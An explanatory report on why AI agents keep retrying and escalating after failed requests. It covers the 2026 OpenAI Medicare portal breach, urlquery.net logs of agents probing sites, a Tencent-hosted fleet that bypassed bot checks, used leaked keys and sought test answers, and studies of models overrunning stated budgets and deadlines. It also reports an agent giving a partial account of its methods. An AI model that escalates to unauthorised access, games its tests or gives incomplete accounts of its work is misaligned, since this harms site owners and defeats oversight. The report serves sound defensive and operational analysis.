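# Limiting an AI agent's retries and searches for alternative sources

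## What an agent does when a request fails

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. Companies use agents to look things up, fill in forms and write software, and much of that work involves sending requests to other people's computers. These requests often fail because a site is down, a page has moved or the data requires a login. The agent may then repeat the request, reword it or look for the same information elsewhere, and the loop has no built-in limit on how long this continues.

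This is usually what people want from an agent, but sometimes it goes badly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government statistics portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). So the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, has to limit how long and how far it may persist. It is easier to set those limits well if the operator knows where in the loop the persistence comes from.

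### One statistic, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent how many homes a country completed last year, a figure that the national statistics office publishes on its website. The agent's work on that task, from the instruction to the final answer or stop, is a *run*, and the run includes any helper agents it starts. (All the runs that one operator has going at the same time make up a *fleet*. One extra request per run is nothing; across a fleet of a thousand runs it is a thousand extra requests.) The run might go like this:

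1. The program around the model sends it the question and a description of the tools. The model outputs a search, which is just the name of the search tool and some words to look for. The program runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
2. The model gets the whole conversation again, now longer, and outputs a call to fetch the statistics office's housing page. The program sends that request over the network.
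3. The office's server does not answer in time. The program writes a line such as "Error: request timed out after 30 seconds" and puts it where the page would have gone.
4. The model gets the conversation again, error included, and outputs either another tool call or an answer.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a response with no tool call. Runs normally end this way in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, and other companies' agents work in much the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation of a coding agent called Copilot CLI, describes the surrounding program as "purely mechanical". The program runs whatever tools the model requests and calls the model again, and the model's output determines when the run stops.

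An error like the timeout in step 3 reaches the model as text in the same conversation as the question, and the model chooses its next action from that text as it would from a search result. An ordinary program would instead stop or follow a branch that a programmer wrote in advance. In an example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool returns the line "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)" with a flag that marks it as an error, and Claude tells the user to try again later. If Claude had also had a browser, it could have tried another weather site. Anthropic advises developers to include in the error what the model should try next, such as retrying after 60 seconds when it has hit a rate limit, because a bare "failed" gives the model little information for choosing its next action.

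The same thing happens when a rule, rather than a fault, blocks the request. If the operator's settings deny a tool call, Claude receives a rejection message instead of the result and, according to Anthropic, "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". These outcomes are very different, and Anthropic does not say how often each occurs.

Some products encourage the agent to keep trying. Copilot CLI has an autopilot mode for working without a person present. If the model stops in that mode without marking the task complete, the program adds a message, where a user's message would go, telling it to continue and to try to resolve any errors before declaring the task done. That is sound advice when a software test fails, but not when the agent reaches a login page.

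### Retry, reword or go elsewhere

Back to the housing page that timed out. Short of giving up, the agent has three kinds of response.

When a request fails, an agent can *retry*, which means sending the same request again. It can also change the request and send it to the same host (the computer behind the site's address), for example by asking for one year of data instead of fifty, correcting a typing error in the address, or guessing the address of this year's file from last year's. Or it can turn to an *alternative source*, meaning another site, service or method, such as the housing ministry's annual report, an international database, or a script in the code runner instead of the browser. One kind of alternative source is a *relay service*, a third-party site that fetches pages for anyone who asks, such as a web archive or a link scanner. An agent can use a relay service to read a host's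 page without contacting that host.

When a request fails, an agent may change the request or try another source, in ways that range from routine to alarming. *Escalation* is moving from an ordinary method to a more intrusive one after a failure. For example, trying four hundred invented addresses to see which exist is escalation, but correcting a misspelt address is not.

Ordinary software, by and large, only retries, and it does so by fixed rules. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which covers the libraries that programs use to call Amazon's cloud services, sets the procedure out in full. When a request fails, the library sorts the error into one of three classes: transient, throttling (the service is turning requests away because too many have arrived) or non-retryable. A non-retryable error goes straight back to the calling program. For the rest, the library checks whether it has used up its attempts,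 by default three including the original request, and if not it waits and sends the same request again. The wait is

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2ⁿ)

where *n* is 0 for the first retry and goes up by one each time, and the base is 50 milliseconds for a transient error and one second for throttling. The random factor keeps a thousand clients that failed together from all coming back together. There is also a quota of 500 tokens, from which each retry after a transient error takes 14, so a client whose requests do nothing but fail runs out after 35 such retries and from then on gets its errors back at once. (These are the values of a 2026 revision that developers must for now switch on themselves.)

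A programmer decides in advance how a conventional program handles a failed request. The program cannot look for a different page, because its code contains the address but not the reason for the request. An agent starts from a question and generates the address itself while working on it. If the request fails, the question is still in the conversation, and the model can write any action that its tools accept.

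Ordinary software sometimes has a fallback too. Pydantic, a company that makes a framework for building agents, lets developers name a second language model to take over when the first one fails. But a developer specified that fallback in advance, and nobody had specified the housing ministry's annual report.

Vendors' terms do little to distinguish these responses. Pydantic's *Retries* lists five things that "retry" can mean in one agent run. In one, code resends an identical request without informing the model. In another, the framework sends the model a message explaining what was wrong with its tool call and asking for a better one, which by the definitions above is usually a changed request. Each of the five has a separate budget. For tool calls, the framework keeps a separate count for each tool and resets it whenever that tool succeeds. This matters for persistence because a fetching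 tool whose failures trigger such messages can fail at one site, succeed at the next, and fail at a third without exhausting a budget of one.

Retries also multiply when both the tool and the model retry. If a fetching tool makes three attempts per call and the model calls it three times, the host receives nine requests, but the conversation shows only three failures.

### Why anyone wants this

An agent that stopped at its first error would be nearly useless. Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing software tests. It runs the tests and three fail, so it reads the files, edits one, and runs the tests again. This time they pass. The agent needed the first failures to know what to fix. A limit of two turns with tools would have ended the run before the edit.

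A revision to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets the model see why a tool rejected its request. For example, a flight-booking tool might reject a date in the past. Under the old wording, software could treat that rejection as a fault in the protocol and withhold the reason from the model. The revision's proponents report that the code editor Cursor, when given only a day and month, would typically send a date in 2024 and then send the same call three times, with no way to find out what was wrong. They expect the change to lead to more finished tasks and fewer calls. An agent that knows why a request failed may need fewer attempts, so persistence doesn't necessarily mean more requests.

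According to Anthropic, when a tool call is missing a required piece of information, Claude corrects it and tries again two or three times before apologising to the user.

### Temporary failures and refusals

How much a further attempt is worth depends on what kind of failure came before it. A *temporary failure* is one that may clear up with nothing changed on the agent's side: a timeout, a dropped connection, an overloaded server. Throttling belongs here too, provided the agent actually waits. A *refusal* comes from a server that is working properly and has declined the request, because it requires a login or because this requester may not have this page. (Some failures are neither. A misspelt address is a mistake, and the cure is to spell it correctly.)

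Ordinary software treats the two differently. AWS's *Retries*, on Amazon's Python library, lists authentication and authorisation failures among the errors that the library never retries, "because sending the same request again cannot change the outcome". Cloudflare's *Retries*, on a framework for building agents, describes a built-in function that makes up to three attempts after any error unless the developer adds a rule. Cloudflare's sample rule stops the retries for all error codes that indicate a fault in the request, including "login required" and "access denied".

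AWS is right that repeating the same request cannot change the outcome, so a program that can only retry has nothing left to try. But an agent that still has an unanswered question can easily infer that a different request might work. A refusal therefore rules out retrying, which is harmless, but not the two responses that can do damage.

If the housing page requires a login, an agent can reasonably get the figure from the ministry's annual report instead, because the refusal covered one page and the number is public. This does not justify trying to get past the login.

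### Reachable and permitted

*Authorisation* here means permission from whoever controls a system for a particular requester to get particular material in a particular way. The statistics office wants the public to read its housing table, so an agent that opens the page as any visitor would is authorised. The same server may hold next month's unreleased figures at an address one digit away from the table's. If somebody forgot to lock the folder, the server will send those figures to anyone who types the address. A server's response shows how someone configured it, which is weak evidence of what the owner meant to allow.

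How an agent gets information matters even when the information is public. An agent that signs in with a password it found in a stranger's published code is not authorised to use that account, even if it only retrieves a number that was already in the press release.

An operator can bar its own agent from a public site, but it cannot grant the agent access to a site that belongs to somebody else. A lack of authorisation also does not settle whether the access was legal. That question is open in the Australian case, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce will consider whether anyone committed an offence.

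### Three limits, and where they sit

An operator can limit an agent's persistence in three ways. A *request cap* is the maximum number of requests allowed per tool, host, run or fleet. A *deadline* is the time when a run must end, whatever the agent is doing. A *destination scope* is the set of hosts, paths, methods and credentials that a run may use.

The request cap and the deadline resemble earlier limits in ordinary software. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a maximum number of retries or a maximum elapsed time to keep overloaded systems from ceasing to work. Advice on retries doesn't need a destination scope, since a retry goes to the same place as the first request.

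The operator can write any of these limits into the prompt, such as "make no more than twenty requests" or "stay on the statistics office's site." The model then reads the limit as text, along with the question and every error message since. When a conversation approaches the length that the model can take in, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. It recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the program inserts each time it calls the model. This keeps the limit in the model's input but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

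An *enforcement point* is a component outside the agent that every request must pass through and that can refuse requests. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers write a check that runs in their own application before each tool call and can block it. A check on the fetching tool alone is not an enforcement point if the agent also has a code runner, because a script can send its own requests.

Even a complete enforcement point does not stop the agent's loop unless it also ends the run. When an agent reaches the cap on Anthropic's web search tool, the search returns the error code "max_uses_exceeded". The error is added to the conversation as text, and the model chooses its next action based on it.

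## How a failed search becomes unauthorised access

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model searching for a figure on skin medicines ended up running commands on an Australian government server. The task had nothing to do with computer security, and the model reached that point through the ordinary loop described above.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from OpenAI and the Australian government. OpenAI gave its account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a statement of 28 September, most of which the news site IT-Online reprinted. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the government's account in *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on 24 September. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. The accounts agree on the outline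 but differ on how firmly the websites refused the agent and how much it took.

### A question about skin medicines

The model was experimental, and OpenAI used it only internally and did not plan to release it. It ran without the full set of safeguards in the company's public products. During training and evaluation, OpenAI gives such models detailed research questions of the kind a user might ask, on many subjects, to improve how they find and analyse public information. One question asked how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI wrote that its models "are supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics". It is unclear whether OpenAI told the model to do this or only expected it to.

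According to Information Age's timeline, the agent first tried an obvious source, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government body that publishes health statistics. It failed to get data that the institute does not make public. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia, where researchers look up totals for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. This happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so both dates appear in reports of the case.

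The accounts first differ in how they describe the obstacle. Albanese said that the model met "repeated blocks" and that it "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like". His deputy, Richard Marles, said that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said more mildly that the model "had difficulty obtaining that information", which could describe a slow page as well as a refusal. Neither side has published the requests and the server's responses, so an outsider can't tell how many refusals there were or exactly what they covered. OpenAI does accept that the model took actions the company had not authorised.

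### What the agent did on the server

A flaw in the portal let someone without an account or password run instructions on the server, and the agent found out how. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

Once it had this access, the agent ran commands. It read technical information about the government reporting system and some of its source code, retrieved internal files, credentials (such as passwords and keys) and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, it did all of this while still trying to find the original figure, the state's spending on skin medicines.

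That list comes from OpenAI's statement of 28 September, and its earlier versions were shorter. When OpenAI first notified Services Australia, by email on 10 September, it wrote that the model had read portions of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back "a small test file". It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Two weeks later a spokesperson told the press that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". OpenAI added credentials to the list four days after that. The most likely explanation is that the company's review was still going on, and Kwon has said as much about its timing. When a company writes in an incident report of this kind that "our review found no evidence", the finding covers only what the review has examined so far.

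Albanese told reporters on 24 September that the agent had been "writing files as well to the internal server" and that investigators were looking into it. At that point, OpenAI had described only a single test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. The government believed that no personal information had leaked and saw no sign of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) notes that the portal holds only aggregate statistics, separately from the systems that process individual claims. Some of the data was unpublished at the time, but the authorities considered it so harmless that they have since released it, according to RTVI's *«Не принял отказ»*, a Russian report that relays the Australian broadcaster ABC. Marles called the impact "relatively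 minor".

The incident was minor because of what Services Australia kept on that server. Neither account gives any reason to think the agent would have behaved differently if the files next to the statistics had been patient records.

### Eight weeks in which nobody knew

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach when it happened. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation work. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and revealed the Medicare case in mid-August. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives the date as 11 August, while the tabled documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, 55 days after the breach.

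The company then waited another 29 days before giving notice. Kwon told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learnt to give notice with partial information. OpenAI emailed the notice at 2.42 in the morning on 10 September to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff check that mailbox once a day and saw the message the next afternoon. Albanese heard about it more than a week later and made it public on 24 September.

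Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Cyprus Mail reported at the time that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it. The government's review finished in November with 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. But it released neither the findings nor the report, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian and was published by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents. So the public still has no independent account of what the server recorded, and the detailed story of the breach comes largely from OpenAI.

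The two sides disagree most about three other government websites. Marles said on 24 September that the agents' activity there appeared "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement four days later. At Victoria's health department, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system, although OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information the department meant to be open. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model using a public map tool had received configuration data and job logs along with the statistics. At the AIHW, agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, although the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

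OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and alerted staff immediately. It has also cut these research environments off from the live internet and now gives the models stored copies of web pages instead.

### The Thai statistics, 6 March

Australia learnt of its case from the company that caused it. Other cases became known through a public log, and one of them shows the steps of an escalation more clearly than anything OpenAI has released.

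The log belongs to urlquery.net, a security service. People submit a suspicious web address, and the service opens the page on its own machine and reports what happened. Many of those reports are public. The service counts as a relay service here, although it wasn't built as one. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, written for Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

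On 6 March 2026 something, apparently an agent, looked for statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand. It requested the data directly but did not get it, then tried a service that converts web pages into plain text. When that failed too, it wrote a small program and submitted it in a form that made the scanner's browser run it.

The first step is what any visitor does. The second is a mild workaround. Many people use text converters, often just to remove adverts, and a site owner may or may not mind. In the third, the agent used somebody else's computer for a purpose its owner had not offered it for. The agent did not break into the Thai site, but it escalated by responding to each failure with a more intrusive step.

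From mid-April, the same technique appears in thousands of requests on urlquery.net. Many targeted the same data sources as a swarm (a group of agents that coordinate with each other) that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. That swarm had been using a German wiki for developers as a message board. Traffic on urlquery.net collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki, which suggests that one operator switched something off. Smaller bursts continued as late as 16 September.

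### New Mexico, Data USA and the Australian institute

In three cases the agents in this log went beyond workarounds and tried to break in. They probed the University of New Mexico's digital library for security holes on 25 and 26 May. They did the same to Data USA, a site that presents American public statistics, on 28 May, and to the AIHW's online charts on 20 and 21 June. According to Cable and colleagues, the agents in all three cases were working on mundane retrieval tasks and had failed to get the data by normal means.

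Each target received only a few probes, and none appears to have worked. OpenAI also reports that attempts to get past the AIHW's access controls failed. A failed probe is still an attempt at unauthorised access. The outcomes in New Mexico and at Services Australia may have differed only because the New Mexico server had a vulnerability where the agent looked.

The absence of successes in the log is limited evidence that no attempt succeeded, because the log contains only public scans that agents submitted through urlquery.net. An agent that used a private scan, another service or its own connection would have left no record in it. Cable and colleagues say they cannot rule out successful attempts by such routes. One attempt that did succeed, the Medicare breach, is known from OpenAI's internal records.

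It is also unclear how the AIHW attempts relate to that breach. ABC found that more than a dozen OpenAI agents had mentioned the institute over 300 times on the German wiki while looking for spending on medicines in districts of Victoria, according to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI пытались получить данные о здравоохранении* (2026), a Russian news agency report. When a protection service blocked the agents, they exchanged suggestions for getting round it, including proxies, page-snapshot services and guesses at file names. A connection looks likely because the subject is so close to the question about skin medicines, but the wiki entries mention neither Medicare nor Services Australia, and ABC treated the link as unproven.

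The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had tried the AIHW first, on 18 June or earlier by American time. The probes in Transluce's log came on 20 and 21 June, so they can't be the same attempts. Most likely, other runs were still working on the same question, or a very similar one, two days after one run had broken into a server while trying to answer it.

### Why the search keeps going

The cases share a few conditions, which together are enough to lead to unauthorised access even if the agent has no goal of breaking into anything.

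One cause is a goal that only an answer can satisfy. An agent might be asked for "spending per person on skin medicines in Victorian communities". If the government does not publish this by community, the person who asked would probably be glad to know that, but an agent that takes the task literally has not finished until it finds a number.

Another factor is how an agent handles a refusal. A person who reaches a login page learns both that the route does not work and what the site's owner wants. An agent needs only the first fact to choose its next action, so it can treat a refusal like a timeout and try another method. This is an inference from what the agents did, since the records that would show the models' reasoning in these cases are mostly unpublished. It fits their behaviour, including at the Medicare portal, where the agent responded to blocks by trying other methods of reaching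 the same goal.

A model can end its run at any time, but stopping is attractive only if someone will accept it as a result. Nobody has agreed to that when the task consists of just a question and a space for the answer. A human researcher would eventually give up on the skin medicines because it was late, she was bored, or she would be embarrassed to tell a colleague what she was about to try. An agent has no such reasons unless its operator or developer supplies them.

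The last condition is that the agent always has something else to try. A model with a browser and a code runner can write another request with almost no effort, and it can send that request through any of the web's many archives, converters and scanners. Suppose a question has no public answer and each new method has a one-in-fifty chance of getting past some barrier. After ten methods, the agent has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, chance of having got past at least one barrier. After a hundred, the chance is 87 per cent.

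The real situation is probably worse than that calculation implies, because agents do not try methods in random order. Agents in these cases began with the ordinary methods, as one would expect, since those are the easiest and most likely to work. If those all fail, only the strange and intrusive ones remain. The longer an agent works on an unanswerable question, therefore, the more likely it is to attempt unauthorised access, even if the model has no particular tendency to do so.

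Runs that end this way must be rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. These figures do not give a rate, because the second counts organisations rather than incidents. Even rare failures matter to anyone who operates many agents, since a failure rate of one in a million would still mean a thousand failures in a billion runs.

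### What the training rewards

Models might also learn this kind of persistence. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a high-scoring attempt got its answer through somebody's unsecured server, and the grader checked only the answer, training also makes the model more likely to use that method again.

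A little arithmetic shows how strong the pull is. Let a correct answer score 1 and let an honest report that the answer is not available score *s*. The agent has just met a refusal, and there is a chance *p* that its next method will produce the answer. If the method is improper, there is a chance *d* that the grader notices, which costs a penalty *k*. Trying the method is then worth more than stopping whenever

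p − d × k > s

A grader that checks only the final answer gives nothing for an honest report and never looks at the method, so *s* and *d* are both zero. The condition shrinks to *p* > 0. Any method with any chance at all beats stopping. (The sum counts only one further method. If the agent can go on to others after that, continuing is worth even more.)

The obvious fix is to raise *s*, giving credit for saying that the data is not public, but this also ends some legitimate searches too early. With *s* at 0.3, the best policy is to stop whenever the next method has less than a 30 per cent chance of success, and that rules out many searches that would have succeeded by proper means on the fourth or fifth try. A developer who wants a useful research agent therefore has reason to keep *s* low. Raising *d* and *k*, by grading how the agent got its answer, avoids this problem but takes more work,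 because a person or a program has to read the whole run. After the Medicare breach, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked for roughly this, telling The Straits Times that tests should look at the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*).

All of that shows what such training could do, but not whether it did so here. OpenAI has explained what its research questions were for, but its explanation of the Medicare task does not cover how it scored the answers. The only outside evidence is the order of events in the urlquery.net log. In November 2025 the apparent agents may have used the service only to look things up. By March they were finding inventive ways round access limits, and by May and June they were trying to get past security. According to Cable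 and colleagues, this progression is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning over one or more training runs.

Their caution is right, because the same sequence has other explanations. They are less confident that the November activity came from the same agents. A newer and more capable model might have replaced an older one, and a capable model can learn a good deal about breaking into websites from its training text without ever being rewarded for doing it. There were also far more requests from April onwards, and with more runs, rare behaviours start to appear in a log even if the model hasn't changed. Telling these explanations apart would require the developer's own records of how often successive versions of one model did this on the same questions and what scores they got for it, because a third party's log contains no scores.

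Whether an agent's persistence comes from training or from the logic of the task matters less to an operator than to a developer, because the agent will send the same requests either way.

### Other companies' agents

The evidence suggests that the cause is not specific to OpenAI's training, though there is less evidence about other companies' models than about OpenAI's. An operator may therefore not avoid the problem by buying a different model.

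The largest case is a fleet of agents that ran on the cloud platform of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, from 28 September to 8 October 2026. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports finding it in the same urlquery.net log. The agents were trying to answer ordinary questions about places in China, such as which entrance of a zoo most people navigate to, using data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. Over the eleven days they made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data, or about 240 a day.

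When Amap blocked the agents, they tried to get past its checks against automated visitors and to reach test systems that Alibaba had not opened to the public. They also used access keys that other people had left in published code. Some searched for the answers to the test they were apparently taking. Most of the attempts failed, but some runs retrieved the data they were looking for.

The OpenAI agents on the German wiki had passed each other tips, so one unusual run could have taught the rest. But Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that the agents on Tencent's cloud communicated with each other in real time. The investigators think these agents behaved alike because they had similar goals and presumably similar designs. Many agents that face the same sort of question and the same sort of refusal can therefore arrive at the same sort of workaround without coordinating.

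The investigators also managed to talk to some of the agents while the fleet was still running, by way of text on their own website that human readers could not see. One agent described itself as an automated research agent whose operator was checking a public fact, the number of entrance labels on a tourist site, with nothing sensitive involved. It added that it was in a restricted environment with no direct connection to the public internet. That is a fair description of the task and leaves out everything of interest about the methods. (The exchange also means that the fleet's last few days were no longer quite undisturbed, since by then some of the agents had read about themselves.)

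A second, smaller piece of evidence comes from benchmark runs, in which people give a model a standard set of test questions and compare the scores. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's post of 14 October about five models from three other developers: M3 and M2.7 from the Chinese company MiniMax, GLM 5 and 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Grok 4.5 from the US company xAI. According to the post, the models attempted "EPA registration and bot-check bypasses" during such runs. The post did not establish that any bypass succeeded. A benchmark run measures an existing model and doesn't train it, so if the finding holds, these models already tended to attempt such bypasses before the runs.

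There is also some evidence on the other side. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the parliamentary committee in October that after the Hugging Face break-in the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no comparable cases on Australian sites. This evidence has some weight because the company was searching its own records, but it covers only one country, and Anthropic's agents have got into other organisations' systems elsewhere.

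### Who was it?

Except in the cases OpenAI has confirmed, these attributions are inferences of varying strength. Cable and colleagues tie the probes at Data USA and the AIHW to OpenAI's swarm because the targets, tactics and timing match. They make no such direct link for New Mexico. Eicher and colleagues traced the map fleet's code to an environment on Tencent's cloud that is consistent with the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models. But customers also run programs on cloud platforms, so the code's location does not prove who started it.

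Asking the agents which model they are hardly helps. Some agents on Tencent's cloud identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. For other entries in the log, both the model and the operator are unknown. Transluce lists one such case in which an agent working on a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner spread its code over 42 separate web addresses, and another in which agents may have searched five archives of historical newspapers.

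The owner of a website that receives such a visit can see less of what happened than the people reading the log. If the request came through a relay service, the site's records show the relay's address. Only the agent's operator has the remaining records, and OpenAI's take a lot of work to review. Information Age reports that, the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data and spending more than half a million US dollars a day on the work.

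## Why the limit should not be left to the agent

The easiest response to cases like these is for the operator to add a limit to the prompt, such as "make no more than twenty requests and give up after ten minutes", and rely on the agent to follow it.

There are four reasons not to rely on that line. The same model that has just decided to continue would have to apply the limit. It reads the limit as text, alongside other text that favors continuing. It may not know how many requests it has sent or how long it has been running. And even if it nearly always complies, an operator with many runs will see some that exceed the limit. Most of this can be measured, and several research groups have done so since 2025.

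### One judgement, used twice

Suppose the agent looking for the housing figure has sent twenty requests and outputs a twenty-first. The model has produced that request, instead of an answer, from a conversation containing the question, the errors and its earlier attempts. If the operator leaves the limit to the model, the same model has to determine from the same conversation that the request should not be sent. Whatever led it to produce another request, such as an overestimate of its chances of success, still affects that decision.

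Models can overestimate their chances of completing a task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, software faults, search questions and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each recording and asked the same model, turn by turn, to estimate how much more budget it needed or to declare the task impossible. On runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget was spent. Their estimates dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

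The search questions are the closest of these tasks to what the agents in Australia were doing. On them, three of the five models scored zero at recognising runs that would fail. (Those runs took only about two to four turns on average, which leaves little time to notice anything.)

Lin and colleagues also calculated the effect of having a program end each run as soon as the model declared it impossible. This would have stopped between 37 and 58 per cent of the failing runs early, depending on the model, and the rest would have run to the end. None of these tasks gave the model a reason to break into anything, so the figures don't measure how it treats a login page. But hopeless searches are the dangerous ones, and the figures do show that a model is a poor judge of when a search has become hopeless.

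### A budget in the prompt

A model that misjudges its chances of success could still keep to a numerical limit. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Call or Not to Call*. They gave models 500 questions, one at a time, with a web search tool and a budget of $10,000. Each prompt stated the price of a search, the number of questions answered, the number of searches made and the number remaining. The researchers varied the allowance by changing the price. At $50 a search, for example, the budget covered 200 searches. They counted every search the models chose to make, including those beyond the allowance.

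Most of the models searched less as the price rose, so the text had some effect. But Wu and colleagues report that the models "systematically exceed the budget". A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed closest to the budget, followed by an open model from OpenAI. Google's Gemma 3 and another version of Qwen3 often overspent even when searches cost more than $50. When the prompt gave only the figures needed to work out how many searches remained, instead of the number itself, all the models failed to regulate their searching.

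The models that Wu and colleagues single out for overspending are openly downloadable and well behind the strongest now in use. GPT-5.5, the only proprietary model in the study, is not among them, so a newer model may well do better. Still, overspending is what one would expect from the way the loop works. The prompt states the budget beside a question the model hasn't answered yet, each further search looks worthwhile when the model considers it alone, and nothing stops the model when the budget reaches zero.

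Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude how many tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) it has for a whole task, with a running countdown. Anthropic calls this budget "advisory".

### Keeping count and telling the time

Wu's models at least received the count with every question. An agent in an ordinary loop has to work it out from the conversation, which leaves out the retries that a tool makes by itself and may leave out requests from a helper agent. Summarizing the older messages can also erase the count.

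Time is harder still, because a language model has no clock and can only infer the time from the text in front of it or look it up. Many models do look it up when they detect the need. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), which covers agents that resume a conversation after a break, four models consulted a clock tool in 157 of 168 cases when the prompt left out the date. A fifth model did so in 1 of 42 cases.

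The largest test of whether agents keep to a stated time comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*. They took 222 tasks, from exam questions to software projects, and added one instruction asking the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Over 1,991 runs, this is how the three agents did, counting a run as on time if it ended within 5 per cent of the request:

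| Agent | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 4% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% | 3% | 34% |

The agents were asked to fill the time but were not forbidden to exceed it, so a small overrun is a mild fault. Most of Astra's overruns were small, but Fable's were not. On the shortest time requested for each task, Fable ran long 79 per cent of the time, with a median of 1.8 times the requested time. In one run with a request of 75 seconds, it spent ten minutes thinking before it looked at a clock. It started counting the 75 seconds only then, and still took about another five minutes to answer.

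Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long some finished runs had taken. The agents relied on timestamps and other clues in the transcript to answer. With the full transcript, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and reached about 2.6 for the other two agents.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that models can estimate the passage of time by relating the amount of text to clock time, although this ability varies from model to model. Such a rough estimate would fail when a server hangs for ten minutes, because the wait adds no text.

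An operator can help by telling the agent how much time it has left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that agents in negotiations lasting four to six minutes did better when every message showed the remaining time than when they knew only the total. But the remaining time then comes from a program outside the agent, which could just as easily end the run when time is up. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko needed such a program in their own experiment. They set a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request for each task, and 41 runs hit it.

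### Rare lapses and many runs

Suppose a future model is much better at all this and goes past its stated limits in only one run in 10,000. An operator with 1,000 runs a day has 30,000 in a month. The chance of at least one lapse in that month is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If training makes the model ten times more reliable, the chance falls to 26 per cent a month, which is still 97 per cent over a year.

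The operator would also struggle to measure the rate of lapses. If *n* test runs produce no lapse, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The operator therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a lapse to support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, and would have to repeat them for each new version of the model. The runs would also have to include unanswerable questions, since those are the questions on which one would expect lapses.

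An external counter can also have faults, and a fault in the counter affects every run. But a counter behaves the same way each time, so a single test that sends one request over the limit will find the most obvious fault, and no similar test exists for a model's judgement.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one hard cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

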